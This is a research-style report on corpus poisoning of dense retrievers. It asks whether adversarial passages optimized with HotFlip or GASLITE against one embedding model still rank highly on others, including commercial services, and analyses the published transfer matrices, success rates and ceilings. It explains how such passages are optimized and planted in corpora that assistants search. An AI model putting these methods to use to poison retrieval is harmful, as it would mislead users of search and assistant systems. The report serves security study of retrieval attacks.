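# Do adversarial retrieval passages transfer between embedding models?

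## Dense retrieval, adversarial passages and how transfer is measured

An adversarial passage is a text that someone has optimized so that a search system, here a dense retriever, ranks it highly for queries it does not answer. Older search engines match keywords, whereas a dense retriever uses a neural network (the encoder, or embedding model) to turn each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It then returns the passages whose vectors score highest against the query's vector. Document search uses dense retrievers, as do chat assistants that look up sources before they answer. In many deployments, outsiders can add texts to the collection being searched (the corpus), for example by posting on Reddit or emailing an inbox that an assistant searches. Adding adversarial passages to a corpus is called corpus poisoning.

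An attacker normally optimizes a passage against one encoder, but the search system may use another, and outsiders often do not know which. A passage transfers if it still ranks highly when the other encoder is used for retrieval. If passages transferred easily, an attacker could optimize them on a free, downloadable model and plant them in any source that a search system indexes. If they hardly transferred, the attacker would first have to identify the target's encoder or get some kind of access to it.

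### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Most later work follows the design in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020). The system, DPR, has one encoder for questions and another for passages. Each is a copy of the language model BERT, trained further on pairs of questions and answering passages, and turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. The passage encoder processes the whole corpus (21 million Wikipedia passages) in advance, so at search time the system only has to encode the question and find the nearest stored vectors. In one of the paper's examples, the question is about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* and the passage that answers it uses the word "villain". A keyword system would have difficulty matching the two expressions, but a dense retriever can match them because their vectors are similar.

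Two formulas for the score are common. Write u for the query's vector and v for the passage's vector, each with n numbers. The dot product multiplies them position by position and adds up the results:

dot(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of the two vectors, where the length ‖u‖ is √(u₁² + … + uₙ²):

cos(u, v) = dot(u, v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Cosine lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between two vectors, while the dot product also depends on their lengths. Suppose a query has the vector (1, 2) and two passages have the vectors (2, 1) and (6, 0). The dot products are 4 and 6, so the second passage ranks higher, but the cosines are 0.80 and 0.45, so the first ranks higher by cosine. The two measures are equal for vectors of length one, as Karpukhin and colleagues note. Some retrievers use other measures (*Neural Approaches to Conversational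 Information Retrieval* (2022) also mentions L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors), but the attacks on dense retrieval that matter here concern dot product and cosine.

The retriever then sorts the passages by score and returns the top k, which might be 10 for a web search but only three or five for an assistant that passes the results to a language model. An adversarial passage succeeds on a query when its score beats that of the k-th best legitimate passage, so the attacker is competing with the corpus's existing passages on the subject.

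Before text enters an encoder, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The tokenizer looks up each token in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the network receives the learned vector for that entry. The builders of a language model choose its vocabulary before training, and anyone who later turns the model into an encoder normally keeps it, because the learned vectors would mean nothing for a different list. Encoders therefore come in families that usually share a vocabulary. DPR and Contriever, an open encoder trained without labelled question-and-answer pairs, both descend from BERT and split text in the same way. Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding models descend from the Qwen3 language model and split text differently, so a string that is one token for one family can be four for another.

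### What the attacker optimizes

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, gave the attack the form that most later studies take up. They leave the retriever and its training data alone and only add new passages to the corpus. Given a set of m sample queries, they look for the text a with the highest mean score:

maximize over a: (1/m) × [s(q₁, a) + s(q₂, a) + … + s(qₘ, a)]

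Here s is the score that the encoder under attack assigns to a query and a passage. The corpus does not appear in the formula, so the attacker need not know what else the system holds. With the dot product, the mean of the scores equals the score against the mean of the query vectors, so the attacker is in effect looking for a text whose vector points towards the mean of the query vectors that this encoder produces. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, used this shortcut and batch processing to cut the time for one passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. To cover a wide range of queries, Zhong and colleagues group the sampled queries into clusters by similarity and make one passage for each cluster.

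The search for the text uses HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) devised to fool text classifiers. Text is hard to optimize because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. HotFlip therefore uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would change if a token's input vector moved slightly in any direction. Combining the gradient at one position with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary gives an estimate of how much each token would raise the score there, and this takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Zhong and colleagues start from an ordinary passage, pick a position at random, compute the true scores of the most promising replacements and keep the best. They repeat this 5,000 times for a passage of 50 tokens. The estimates, scores and candidate tokens all come from a single encoder, and no step tests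 whether the passage would also score highly with a second one.

The optimized passages are mostly gibberish, though they often include words related to the target queries. One that Zhong and colleagues produced for a cluster of basketball questions contains "rookie", "russell" and "bulls" among dozens of unrelated fragments.

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) describes a side effect of this dependence on one vocabulary. The optimizer works on tokens, but an attacker can only insert text. When the retriever tokenizes that text, it may produce quite different tokens, and the passage then loses much of its score, even on the model it was optimized against. The paper's own gradient-based method, GASLITE, discards any candidate whose tokens change when they are converted to text and back. A test of transfer therefore has to insert the text and let the target model's own tokenizer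 process it. Feeding in the optimized token IDs would overstate the attack's success on the source model, and those IDs are meaningless to a model with another vocabulary.

### One query or many

Attacks differ in how many queries one passage targets. A single-query passage targets one known query, such as a question the attacker expects a particular user to ask. A many-query passage targets a broad set of queries and is tested on ones not used to optimize it. Most earlier work on attacking retrieval used single-query passages, and Zhong and colleagues presented the many-query setting as harder and more realistic for open platforms.

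Even with full access to the encoder, attacking general queries is much harder than attacking a single known query. Ben-Tov and Sharif made single-query passages against nine open encoders, and every passage ranked first for its query. When they targeted general queries from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries, 100 passages together reached the top 10 for only about 5 to 20 per cent of unseen queries on most of the encoders. They also studied an intermediate case, which they think is closest to real search-engine manipulation, where the attacker targets all queries about one concept, such as Harry Potter. In this case, ten passages reached the top 10 for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine encoders, averaged over eight concepts.

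The difference matters for transfer in two ways. On the new encoder, a single-query passage only has to be close to one query vector, while a many-query passage must be close to many. A single-query passage can also contain the query's own words, which any competent encoder will match to the query.

In this literature, "transfer" can also mean that passages optimized for one subject area work in another, with the same encoder. Zhong and colleagues optimized 50 passages on queries from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, and inserted them into FiQA, a corpus of financial questions and answers. With Contriever as the retriever for both, the passages reached the top 20 for 94.1 per cent of the FiQA queries. The same paper includes a short test of transfer between encoders, where the highest success rate was below 0.5 per cent.

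### Source, target and the transfer matrix

Most of the vocabulary for transfer between models comes from research on image classifiers, which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reviews. The source model is the encoder the attacker optimized the passage against, and the target model is the encoder of the system the experimenter then tests it on. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target's weights and black-box if not. HotFlip needs gradients, so it is white-box with respect to its source model, but it is black-box when used against a different target. In direct transfer, the simplest form of this black-box attack, the attacker uses the passage unchanged on a target they have had no earlier access to.

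Some black-box attacks do not involve transfer. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot see an encoder's weights but can send it texts and get vectors back, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can. The method proposes thousands of short prefixes, requests their vectors, and concentrates on the kinds of prefix that scored best, using up to 150,000 requests for one passage by default. The resulting passage is tailored to the target, so its success there is not evidence of transfer. Only a separate experiment, which tests prefixes made on one encoder against the others, measures transfer. Some attackers instead optimize against a surrogate, a model they control and use in place of the target. Their success then depends partly on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

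Researchers usually present direct transfer as a transfer matrix, a table with the source models along one side and the target models along the other. Each cell holds the success rate of passages made on one model and tested on another, except on the diagonal, where passages are tested on the model they were made on. Li and colleagues built a matrix for seven open retrievers, and Chang and colleagues built one for eight encoders, some of them commercial. Papers differ on which side lists the source models, so it helps to check before reading a matrix. The table is not symmetric, because passages made on model A may do well on B while those made on B fail on A.

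### Success rates

Studies compare encoders by the ranks passages reach, because each encoder scores similarity on its own scale. In the single-query tests of Ben-Tov and Sharif, the attacker's message with no optimized text attached had an average cosine of 0.685 with the target query on the encoder E5, but it never reached the top 10, because E5 gives high cosines to almost any pair of texts. On another encoder, MiniLM, a message padded with copies of the query had a lower average cosine, 0.618, and reached the top 10 for a third of the queries.

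The usual measure is the attack success rate at k (ASR@k), the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage appears in the top k results. If an experimenter inserts 50 passages, tests 1,000 queries and finds an adversarial passage in the top 20 for 120 of them, ASR@20 is 12 per cent. The result is the same whether one passage or thirty accounted for those 120 queries, and whether a query returned one adversarial passage or five. Ben-Tov and Sharif call this measure appeared@k.

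Chang and colleagues report Recall@5. For each query, they insert one malicious item and score 1 if it is among the five results and 0 otherwise, then average over 100 queries for each dataset. This amounts to ASR@5 with a single passage tailored to each query. It is narrower than the usual meaning of recall in information retrieval, which is the share of all relevant documents that the system finds.

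Gu and colleagues describe the fooling rate as the most popular measure for images. Unlike the ASR, it considers only the adversarial examples that fooled the source model, and measures the share of them that also fool the target. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 queries at the source, and 12 of those 60 also succeed at the target. The fooling rate is 20 per cent. If no other query succeeds at the target, the ASR there is 12 per cent. A reader who confuses the two measures will badly misjudge the attack.

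### Reading a transfer figure

A success rate on the target model means little by itself. It needs two companions. The first is a ceiling, the success of an attack made directly on the target under the same conditions. The second is a control, the success of plain, unoptimized text about the query. The figures in this table are invented:

| Passage | Tested on encoder A | Tested on encoder B |
|---|---|---|
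| Optimized on A | 90% | 10% |
| Optimized on B | 25% | 80% |
| Plain text about the query (control) | 3% | 4% |

Passages made on A succeed on 10 per cent of queries against B. The ceiling is 80 per cent, the diagonal entry in B's column, because that is what an attacker with full access to B achieves. The passages' 90 per cent success rate on A is the wrong yardstick, because B may be harder or easier to attack than A. The raw transfer ratio is therefore 10/80, or 0.125. This overstates the transfer, because plain text without any optimization already succeeds on 4 per cent of queries. Subtracting this control rate from both numbers gives (10 − 4)/(80 − 4) = 6/76, or about 0.08. If the control rate were 10 per cent, the corrected ratio would be zero, and all the apparent transfer would come from the passage being on topic.

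Results from small samples also need some caution. With 100 test queries, the difference between 10 and 4 per cent is six queries, and a rate of 10 per cent has a standard error of about three percentage points.

Transfer rates need to be compared with a ceiling, the success rate of an attack made directly on the target model. Without one, it is easy to misread a failed transfer, because a passage meant to match many queries can fail even on the model it was built for. When Zhong and colleagues attacked DPR directly with a single passage, the success rate was 0.0 per cent on NQ queries, which this version of DPR was trained for. If a passage built on another model also scored zero there, the result would not show whether attacks transfer. With 50 passages the direct attack reached 18.8 per cent, so a transfer rate of zero would be some evidence against transfer. In work on images that Gu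 and colleagues summarize, Liang and colleagues make this comparison by dividing the effect of the transferred attack by the effect of an attack made on the target.

The ceiling for judging transfer depends on the strength of the attack used to set it. On the same single-query task against E5, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the method of Zhong and colleagues reached the top 10 for 35 per cent of queries, while their own GASLITE did so for all of them. The same transferred rate would therefore be almost three times as high relative to the weaker ceiling. For tasks in which even the best attack falls short, Ben-Tov and Sharif also compute a hypothetical "perfect" attack, which uses no text and places a vector exactly at the centre of the target queries. They caution that this is a strong reference but not a strict maximum, since the centre of the queries may not be the best place for reaching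 the top k.

Chang and colleagues and Ben-Tov and Sharif both insert the attacker's message without optimized text as a control, and in their single-query tests it almost never surfaces. The message alone does not explain the attacks' success, but this control cannot separate the effect of optimization from that of word overlap with the query. Both teams also test the message with the query itself pasted in, which does surprisingly well on some encoders. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, it reached the top 10 for 31 per cent of queries on the weakest pairing and for 96 per cent on Contriever. On GTR-T5 it reached the top 10 for 57 per cent, while the HotFlip-style attack, with full access to that encoder, did so for only 27 per cent. An optimized single-query passage that scores 30 per cent on an unfamiliar encoder may therefore be doing worse than a copy of the query would.

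### Why figures from different papers do not line up

The experiments on which the evidence about transfer rests differ in almost every setting that affects the success rate:

| Study | Queries per passage | k | Optimized text | Passages inserted | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | many | 20 | 50 tokens | 1 to 500 | NQ (2.7 million passages), MS MARCO (8.8 million) |
| Li and colleagues, transfer tests | many | 20 | 50 tokens | 10 or 50 | NQ, MS MARCO |
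| Ben-Tov and Sharif | one, one concept, or many | mostly 10 | 100 tokens after a fixed message | 1 to 100 | mainly MS MARCO |
| Chang and colleagues, transfer tests | one | 5 | 10 tokens before a fixed message, by default | 1 per query | FiQA (about 58,000 passages) |

Each of these columns can change a result substantially. With ten passages aimed at one concept, Ben-Tov and Sharif found nearly complete success on all nine encoders at k = 100, but at k = 10 average success exceeded 50 per cent on only six. The number of passages matters as much. Zhong and colleagues report that success on NQ against ANCE, another open retriever, rises from 1.0 per cent with one passage to 14.7 with ten and 34.3 with fifty. Passage length has a smaller effect. With fifty passages against a fine-tuned version of Contriever, they measured 63.5 per cent success for passages of 10 tokens, 81.6 for 20, and no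 further gain up to 100.

Corpus size is the least straightforward of the four. Adding legitimate passages to a given corpus can raise but never lower the score that an adversarial passage has to beat. But Chang and colleagues found no visible relation between corpus size and attack success across 11 datasets, the largest more than 300 times the size of the smallest. They argue that competition from legitimate documents matters more, and they measure it by the score of the fifth-ranked legitimate document. On MS MARCO, this score averaged 0.82 for queries where their attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. So transfer rates on FiQA and NQ come from corpora that differ in how much good competing text they hold for their queries, and the number of passages does not capture that difference.

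Dividing by the ceiling removes part of the problem, since the ceiling comes from the same corpus, k and budget. But a single-query result near 100 per cent and a many-query result near 10 per cent still measure different things. Results can also differ under identical settings. When Li and colleagues reran the published code of Zhong and colleagues with one passage against the fine-tuned Contriever on NQ, they got a success rate of 48.4 per cent, while the original paper reports 0.5 per cent. They suspect a typing error in the original and had received no reply from Zhong and colleagues. Most of their other reruns were much closer to the original results, but a comparison based on that one figure would have been off by a factor of nearly 100.

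## Transfer between open retrievers and their fine-tuned versions

Between 2023 and 2026, three studies took many-query passages optimized on one open encoder and tested them, unchanged, on other open encoders. Zhong and colleagues used five encoders, Li and colleagues (2025) used seven, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) used eight, six of which derive from large language models. Nearly every success rate was at or close to zero. Some of these results are weaker evidence against transfer than others, because several of the target encoders resist even an attacker who has their weights.

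### The same encoder on a different corpus

The success of Contriever passages from NQ on the financial corpus FiQA was typical. Zhong and colleagues also made 50 passages from MS MARCO queries and tested both sets on seven corpora. The table gives the ASR@20, with Contriever as the retriever throughout.

| Corpus | Content | Size (passages) | Made from NQ queries | Made from MS MARCO queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
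| HotpotQA | multi-step questions, Wikipedia | 5.2 million | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FEVER | fact checking, Wikipedia | 5.4 million | 97.9% | 86.4% |
| Quora | duplicate questions | 522,000 | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| FiQA | finance | 58,000 | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| TREC-COVID | biomedical papers | 171,000 | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| SCIDOCS | citations between scientific papers | 26,000 | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| ArguAna | arguments and counter-arguments | 8,700 | 69.6% | 69.8% |

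The attack did worst on the two smallest corpora, so a large number of competing passages can't explain those results. ArguAna's queries are probably unlike anything in the attacker's sample, because each is a whole argument. They average 193 words, compared with 9 for NQ queries.

One possible explanation is that the test queries resembled the training queries. To check this, Zhong and colleagues gave each test query only one of the 50 Contriever passages, the one made for the closest cluster of training queries. On HotpotQA, which like NQ consists of questions about Wikipedia, the success rate fell only from 100.0 to 97.9 per cent. On FiQA it fell from 94.1 to 74.0 per cent, and on SCIDOCS from 76.1 to 28.6 per cent. So on subjects far from the training queries, much of the success came from passages made for other clusters.

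GASLITE, the stronger attack of Ben-Tov and Sharif, also works across query sets, and works best on those with a narrow subject, such as FiQA and SciFact (scientific claims). They also tested reuse in OpenWebUI, a chat program that answers questions from documents its user uploads and by default retrieves them with the open encoder MiniLM. The test used the same encoder the passages were made for, but changed the corpus, the queries and the preparation of the text. The corpus was the seven Harry Potter books, and they inserted ten passages into the first one. They had already made these passages for MiniLM from MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter. The program then cut the books into chunks by its own rules, often merging an adversarial passage with ordinary text. An adversarial passage still reached the top three results for 13 of 20 new questions, compared with one of 20 for the attacker's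 message without optimized text.

### A different encoder on the same corpus

Zhong and colleagues report their test of transfer between encoders in a single paragraph. They tested Contriever, Contriever-ms (Contriever further trained on MS MARCO), DPR-nq (DPR trained on NQ), DPR-mul (DPR trained on several datasets) and ANCE. The success rate was below 0.5 per cent between similar models, such as from Contriever to Contriever-ms, and they found no transfer between model families. They give no matrix of results and don't state how many passages they inserted for this test, though they use 50 for most of the paper's experiments. Zhong and colleagues concluded that an attacker would find it hard to rely on transfer, a common strategy against other kinds of model, when the target system's weights are unknown.

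They also tested 50 adversarial passages made for Contriever on BM25, the standard keyword method, which scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. No NQ test query returned any of these adversarial passages in the top 20.

Li and colleagues published the first full transfer matrix in 2025. They say the 2023 paper left the question open, although it does address it in a short paragraph. They tested the original five encoders plus TAS-B, which learned by imitating another model's scores, and Dragon+, which they describe as state of the art. They optimized passages on each of the seven with NQ training queries, inserted them into the NQ corpus and ran the 3,452 NQ test queries through every encoder. They did this with 10 passages and with 50, using both the 2023 HotFlip code and their own faster version.

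Each combination of budget and version of HotFlip has a matrix of 49 cells, 42 of them off the diagonal. Most of those 42 are 0.0 per cent, and Li and colleagues describe the exceptions as rare and their effects as minimal. With 3,452 queries, a rate that rounds to 0.0 means that on average fewer than two queries per run returned an adversarial passage. The two versions of HotFlip search differently and produce different texts, so the failure to transfer does not depend on one implementation. Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion on MS MARCO but omitted those figures for lack of space.

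All seven of those encoders are small by current standards, and most are related. The 2026 study by Li and colleagues covers a wider range, with two small encoders (Contriever and the multilingual BGE-M3) and six that have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Of those six, Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE are general-purpose, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialize in queries that take some reasoning to match. The study's Contriever is the MS MARCO version, which the earlier papers call Contriever-ms.

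For each of eight encoders, Li and colleagues made 50 passages of 50 tokens on each of three datasets (NQ, MS MARCO and HotpotQA), and repeated this with five random seeds. They then inserted each encoder's passages into the corpora of the other seven, which gave 56 source-target pairs and 168 results over the three datasets. Every result was below 1 per cent, including those for pairs with a common Qwen ancestor. The paper omits the full matrix because the values are so uniformly low.

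"Below 1 per cent" is less precise than "0.0 per cent". On HotpotQA's 7,405 test queries, it allows up to 74 successes. The difference is small for most practical purposes, but it matters when the ceiling is itself only a few per cent.

### Which zeros are evidence against transfer

How much each zero proves depends on the ceiling for its target. These are the ceilings from the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, with 50 passages:

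| Target encoder | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (MS MARCO version) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (8B) | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results for GTE, in the bottom row, are not evidence for or against transfer. HotFlip with full access to GTE did not get a single passage into the top 20 on any dataset, so passages made for other retrievers could hardly have done better. The same applies wherever the ceiling, the success rate with full access to the target, is below 1 per cent, as it is for ReasonIR on MS MARCO and HotpotQA, and for Qwen3-Embedding and Linq on MS MARCO. Together with the three GTE entries, that makes 7 of the 24 combinations of target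 and dataset. Each combination has seven possible sources, so 49 of the 168 transfer results (29 per cent) would have been below 1 per cent even if transferred passages had worked as well as passages made for the target.

The top row gives strong evidence against transfer to Contriever. A direct attack on Contriever reaches between 89 and 99.5 per cent of queries, while passages made on the other seven encoders reach less than 1 per cent. Contriever is the easiest target in the study, but practically all of that ease depends on access to its weights.

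The conclusion is weaker for targets in the middle of the table. Qwen3-Embedding has a ceiling of 5.2 per cent on NQ, and the published bound does not rule out a transfer rate just under 1 per cent, which would be almost a fifth of that ceiling. On HotpotQA the bound is much tighter, at under 2 per cent of the ceiling for BGE-M3 and just over 2 per cent for Linq.

The source model also needs a check. If a passage fails on the encoder it was made for, as passages made on GTE most clearly do, its failure on a second encoder is no surprise. A fair test of whether working attacks transfer therefore needs a reasonable success rate on both the source and the target when each is attacked directly. With an arbitrary threshold of 20 per cent, four encoders qualify on HotpotQA (Contriever, BGE-M3, Linq and ReasonEmbed), which gives 12 source–target pairs. Three qualify on NQ, which gives 6 pairs, and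 only Contriever qualifies on MS MARCO, which gives none. By this standard, 18 of the 168 results are fair tests, and all 18 are negative, some strongly so. On HotpotQA, direct attacks succeed on 55.0 per cent of queries for BGE-M3 and 99.5 per cent for Contriever, but the transfer rate between the two is below 1 per cent in both directions.

The older and smaller matrix is the better test in this respect. The ceilings that Li and colleagues measured on NQ in 2025 were:

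| Target encoder | 10 passages, 2023 code | 10 passages, faster version | 50 passages, 2023 code | 50 passages, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 97.2% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms | 84.0% | 82.5% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| ANCE | 14.3% | 22.2% | 34.5% | 43.4% |
| DPR-mul | 7.0% | 11.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| DPR-nq | 1.3% | 2.9% | 7.0% | 12.0% |

Direct attacks with 50 passages succeed on more than 20 per cent of queries for four of these five encoders, so 12 of the 20 source-target pairs are fair tests of transfer. The fifth encoder, DPR-nq, is a poor target, especially with 10 passages, when a direct attack using the 2023 code succeeds on 1.3 per cent of queries. Li and colleagues report that the direct attack remains effective even on Dragon+, one of the two newer encoders.

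Zhong and colleagues also attacked BM25 directly, by searching for the text with the highest BM25 score for each group of queries. The search produced passages that repeat one word, such as "what" 50 times, and fifty of these passages had no effect on retrieval. Since even this direct attack had a success rate of 0 per cent, the failure of the Contriever passages on BM25 is weak evidence about transfer. The results do show that a passage meant for many different queries works poorly against keyword search, because 50 tokens cannot contain the important words of very many questions.

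All three studies count a passage as successful only if it reaches the top 20. In the NQ corpus of 2.7 million passages, a transferred passage could rise from the middle of the ranking to position 200 and still count as a failure. Such a rise would be of little use to an attacker, but it would suggest that the two encoders have something in common. None of the three studies includes a plain-text control, but one would make no difference at success rates this low.

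### Ceilings under a stronger attack

These ceilings all come from HotFlip. With GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif reach 100 per cent for a single known query on all nine of their encoders, but the ceilings for broader settings vary greatly. The table shows the share of unseen queries with an adversarial passage in the top 10, first for queries about one concept (averaged over eight concepts) and then for general MS MARCO queries. Two of the encoders, mMPNet and aMPNet, come from the same language model, MPNet.

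| Target encoder | One concept, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | General queries, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-ms | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
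| aMPNet | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ben-Tov and Sharif also examined transfer between encoders, under their different assumptions about what the attacker knows. They had not optimized GASLITE's passages for transfer, and they suggest that later work could use existing transfer techniques to improve it. Their ceilings show which settings would make a transfer test informative. Every target can be attacked with single-query passages, so any failure to transfer is real. With general queries, a zero on aMPNet or MiniLM would be as uninformative as the zeros on GTE, even with 100 passages and the best available optimizer. Concept queries fall between the two. With ten passages, all nine ceilings are above 26 per cent, so a full transfer matrix for passages aimed at more than one query would be easiest to interpret in this setting.

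Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried GASLITE, the stronger attack, on two encoders derived from large language models, the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model (0.6 billion parameters) and Stella (1.5 billion parameters, derived from Qwen2). Its passages reached the top 10 for every single-query target. With concept queries, Qwen3-Embedding was about as vulnerable as the average small encoder and Stella somewhat less so. HotFlip's low ceilings on the larger models may therefore partly reflect the limits of HotFlip, though nobody has shown this for GTE. The GTE in the 2026 study has 7 billion parameters and derives from Qwen2, while the GTE-ModernBERT model that GASLITE attacked successfully is a different and much smaller encoder. Li and colleagues leave the cause of GTE's resistance open, partly because its developers have not documented how they trained it.

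A higher direct success rate makes a transfer test easier to interpret, but it does not make the passages transfer. If GASLITE raised the direct success rate on GTE from 0 to 50 per cent while transferred passages stayed below 1 per cent, the evidence against transfer would be stronger. If transferred passages also improved, HotFlip's near-zero results would be due to a weak optimizer. The three HotFlip studies cannot show which would happen with many-query passages.

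### Contriever and its fine-tuned version

Among practical cases, transfer seems most likely between an open encoder and its fine-tuned versions. Many organizations fine-tune an open encoder on their own data, and an attacker can often guess which one they started from. The best evidence comes from Contriever and Contriever-ms. Contriever-ms was fine-tuned from Contriever's weights and has the same architecture and vocabulary. Both models split any text into identical tokens, so differences in tokenization cannot explain a failure to transfer between them.

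Both encoders are also unusually easy to attack directly. In a separate 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues optimized passages to resemble the corpus, without using any queries. Adversarial passages amounting to 0.01 per cent of the corpus, or about one passage for ArguAna, reached the top 20 for more than 80 per cent of queries on both encoders, on both FiQA and ArguAna. Yet Zhong and colleagues report a transfer rate below 0.5 per cent from the first encoder to the second, even though these two should be the most likely pair in these studies to share weak points.

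How strong this result is depends on the ceiling for Contriever-ms, over which the two papers disagree. The disagreement extends well beyond the figure for a single passage on NQ:

| Test on Contriever-ms | Published in 2023 | Rerun of the same code | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, 1 passage | 0.5% | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| NQ, 10 passages | 52.5% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| NQ, 50 passages | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
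| MS MARCO, 1 passage | 2.4% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| MS MARCO, 10 passages | 20.9% | 60.9% | 63.2% |
| MS MARCO, 50 passages | 34.9% | 95.3% | 90.7% |

The rerun's results are higher in all six rows, and by 60 percentage points on MS MARCO with 50 passages. The typing error that Li and colleagues suspect could account for the first row, but a difference in set-up seems a likelier explanation for the whole pattern, although neither paper identifies one. Chance does not explain the first row, because the rerun's result for one passage had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points over five seeds.

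How much the 2023 figure shows about transfer depends on how many passages the attack used. If it used one, the published results make the figure worthless as evidence, because the direct attack's success rate was only 0.5 per cent, no higher than the upper bound for the transferred attack. The rerun's direct success rate was 48.4 per cent, which would mean that transferred passages kept at most about 1 per cent of the direct attack's success. If the attack used 50 passages, which is more likely, the choice between the published and rerun rates hardly matters. Transferred passages then kept at most 0.6 per cent of the direct attack's success by the published rate and 0.5 per cent by the rerun's.

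The 2025 matrix includes this pair in both directions and with both versions of HotFlip, and direct attacks reach more than 80 per cent of queries on each model. Even the exceptions in that matrix are minimal, so it supports the 2023 finding without depending on the disputed numbers. The matrix also includes DPR-nq and DPR-mul, which share an architecture and a starting language model but were trained on different data. They are a weaker test because a direct attack with 50 passages reaches only 7 to 12 per cent of queries on DPR-nq.

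The Contriever result does not show that all fine-tuning protects an encoder, because training on MS MARCO changed Contriever a great deal. Ben-Tov and Sharif measure retrieval on MS MARCO queries by nDCG@10, a score that rises when relevant passages appear nearer the top. Contriever scores 20.55 per cent and Contriever-ms 40.72. A company that briefly trains an already good encoder on a few thousand pairs of its own may change it much less. These tests include no such lightly tuned model. They also include no series of checkpoints from a single training run, which would show how quickly a passage loses its effect as the weights change.

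Both papers by Li's group used the developers' published models as they were, so their matrices also leave out two other common changes, quantization and truncation. Quantization stores an encoder's weights or its vectors with fewer digits to save memory, and truncation keeps only the first part of each vector, for instance 256 numbers out of 1,024. Passages would probably survive these changes better than they survive training on half a million new queries, since a compressed copy is useful only if it ranks passages much as the original does. But a passage optimized on the full model is an unusual text, and its score may not hold up as well as the scores of ordinary passages.

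## Transfer to commercial embedding services and within model families

The near-zero transfer rates between open encoders all come from passages aimed at many queries at once. Transfer is often much higher when a passage targets one known query, and most of the evidence on commercial embedding services comes from such tests. Attackers cannot download these services' models, and the providers publish little about how they work.

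### The transfer matrix of Chang and colleagues

Chang and colleagues tested eight encoders. The five open ones are GTE-ModernBERT (not the GTE that resisted HotFlip), the MS MARCO version of Contriever, and Qwen3-Embedding in its 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameter sizes. The other three are commercial. Alibaba Cloud sells text-embedding-v4, which Chang and colleagues call Qwen-v4 and count as part of the Qwen family, while Voyage AI sells voyage-3.5-lite and OpenAI sells text-embedding-3-small.

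For each target query, the attack inserted one message with a ten-token prefix into FiQA. Unlike HotFlip, which needs gradients, this method needs only embedding vectors, so a commercial model can be the source as well as the target. The matrix gives Recall@5 as a percentage. The last column is the mean over the seven other source models, calculated for this report from their cells.

| Target | GTE | Contriever | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Voyage | OpenAI | Qwen-v4 | Mean from other sources |
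|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 46 |
| Contriever | 40 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 91 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 81 |
| Voyage | 60 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
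| Qwen-v4 | 70 | 60 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 81 |

Direct attacks, shown on the diagonal, set the ceiling at 100 per cent for seven targets and 90 per cent for OpenAI's model. Because none of these targets resists a direct attack, a low score off the diagonal is evidence that transfer failed. The mean off the diagonal is 61 per cent.

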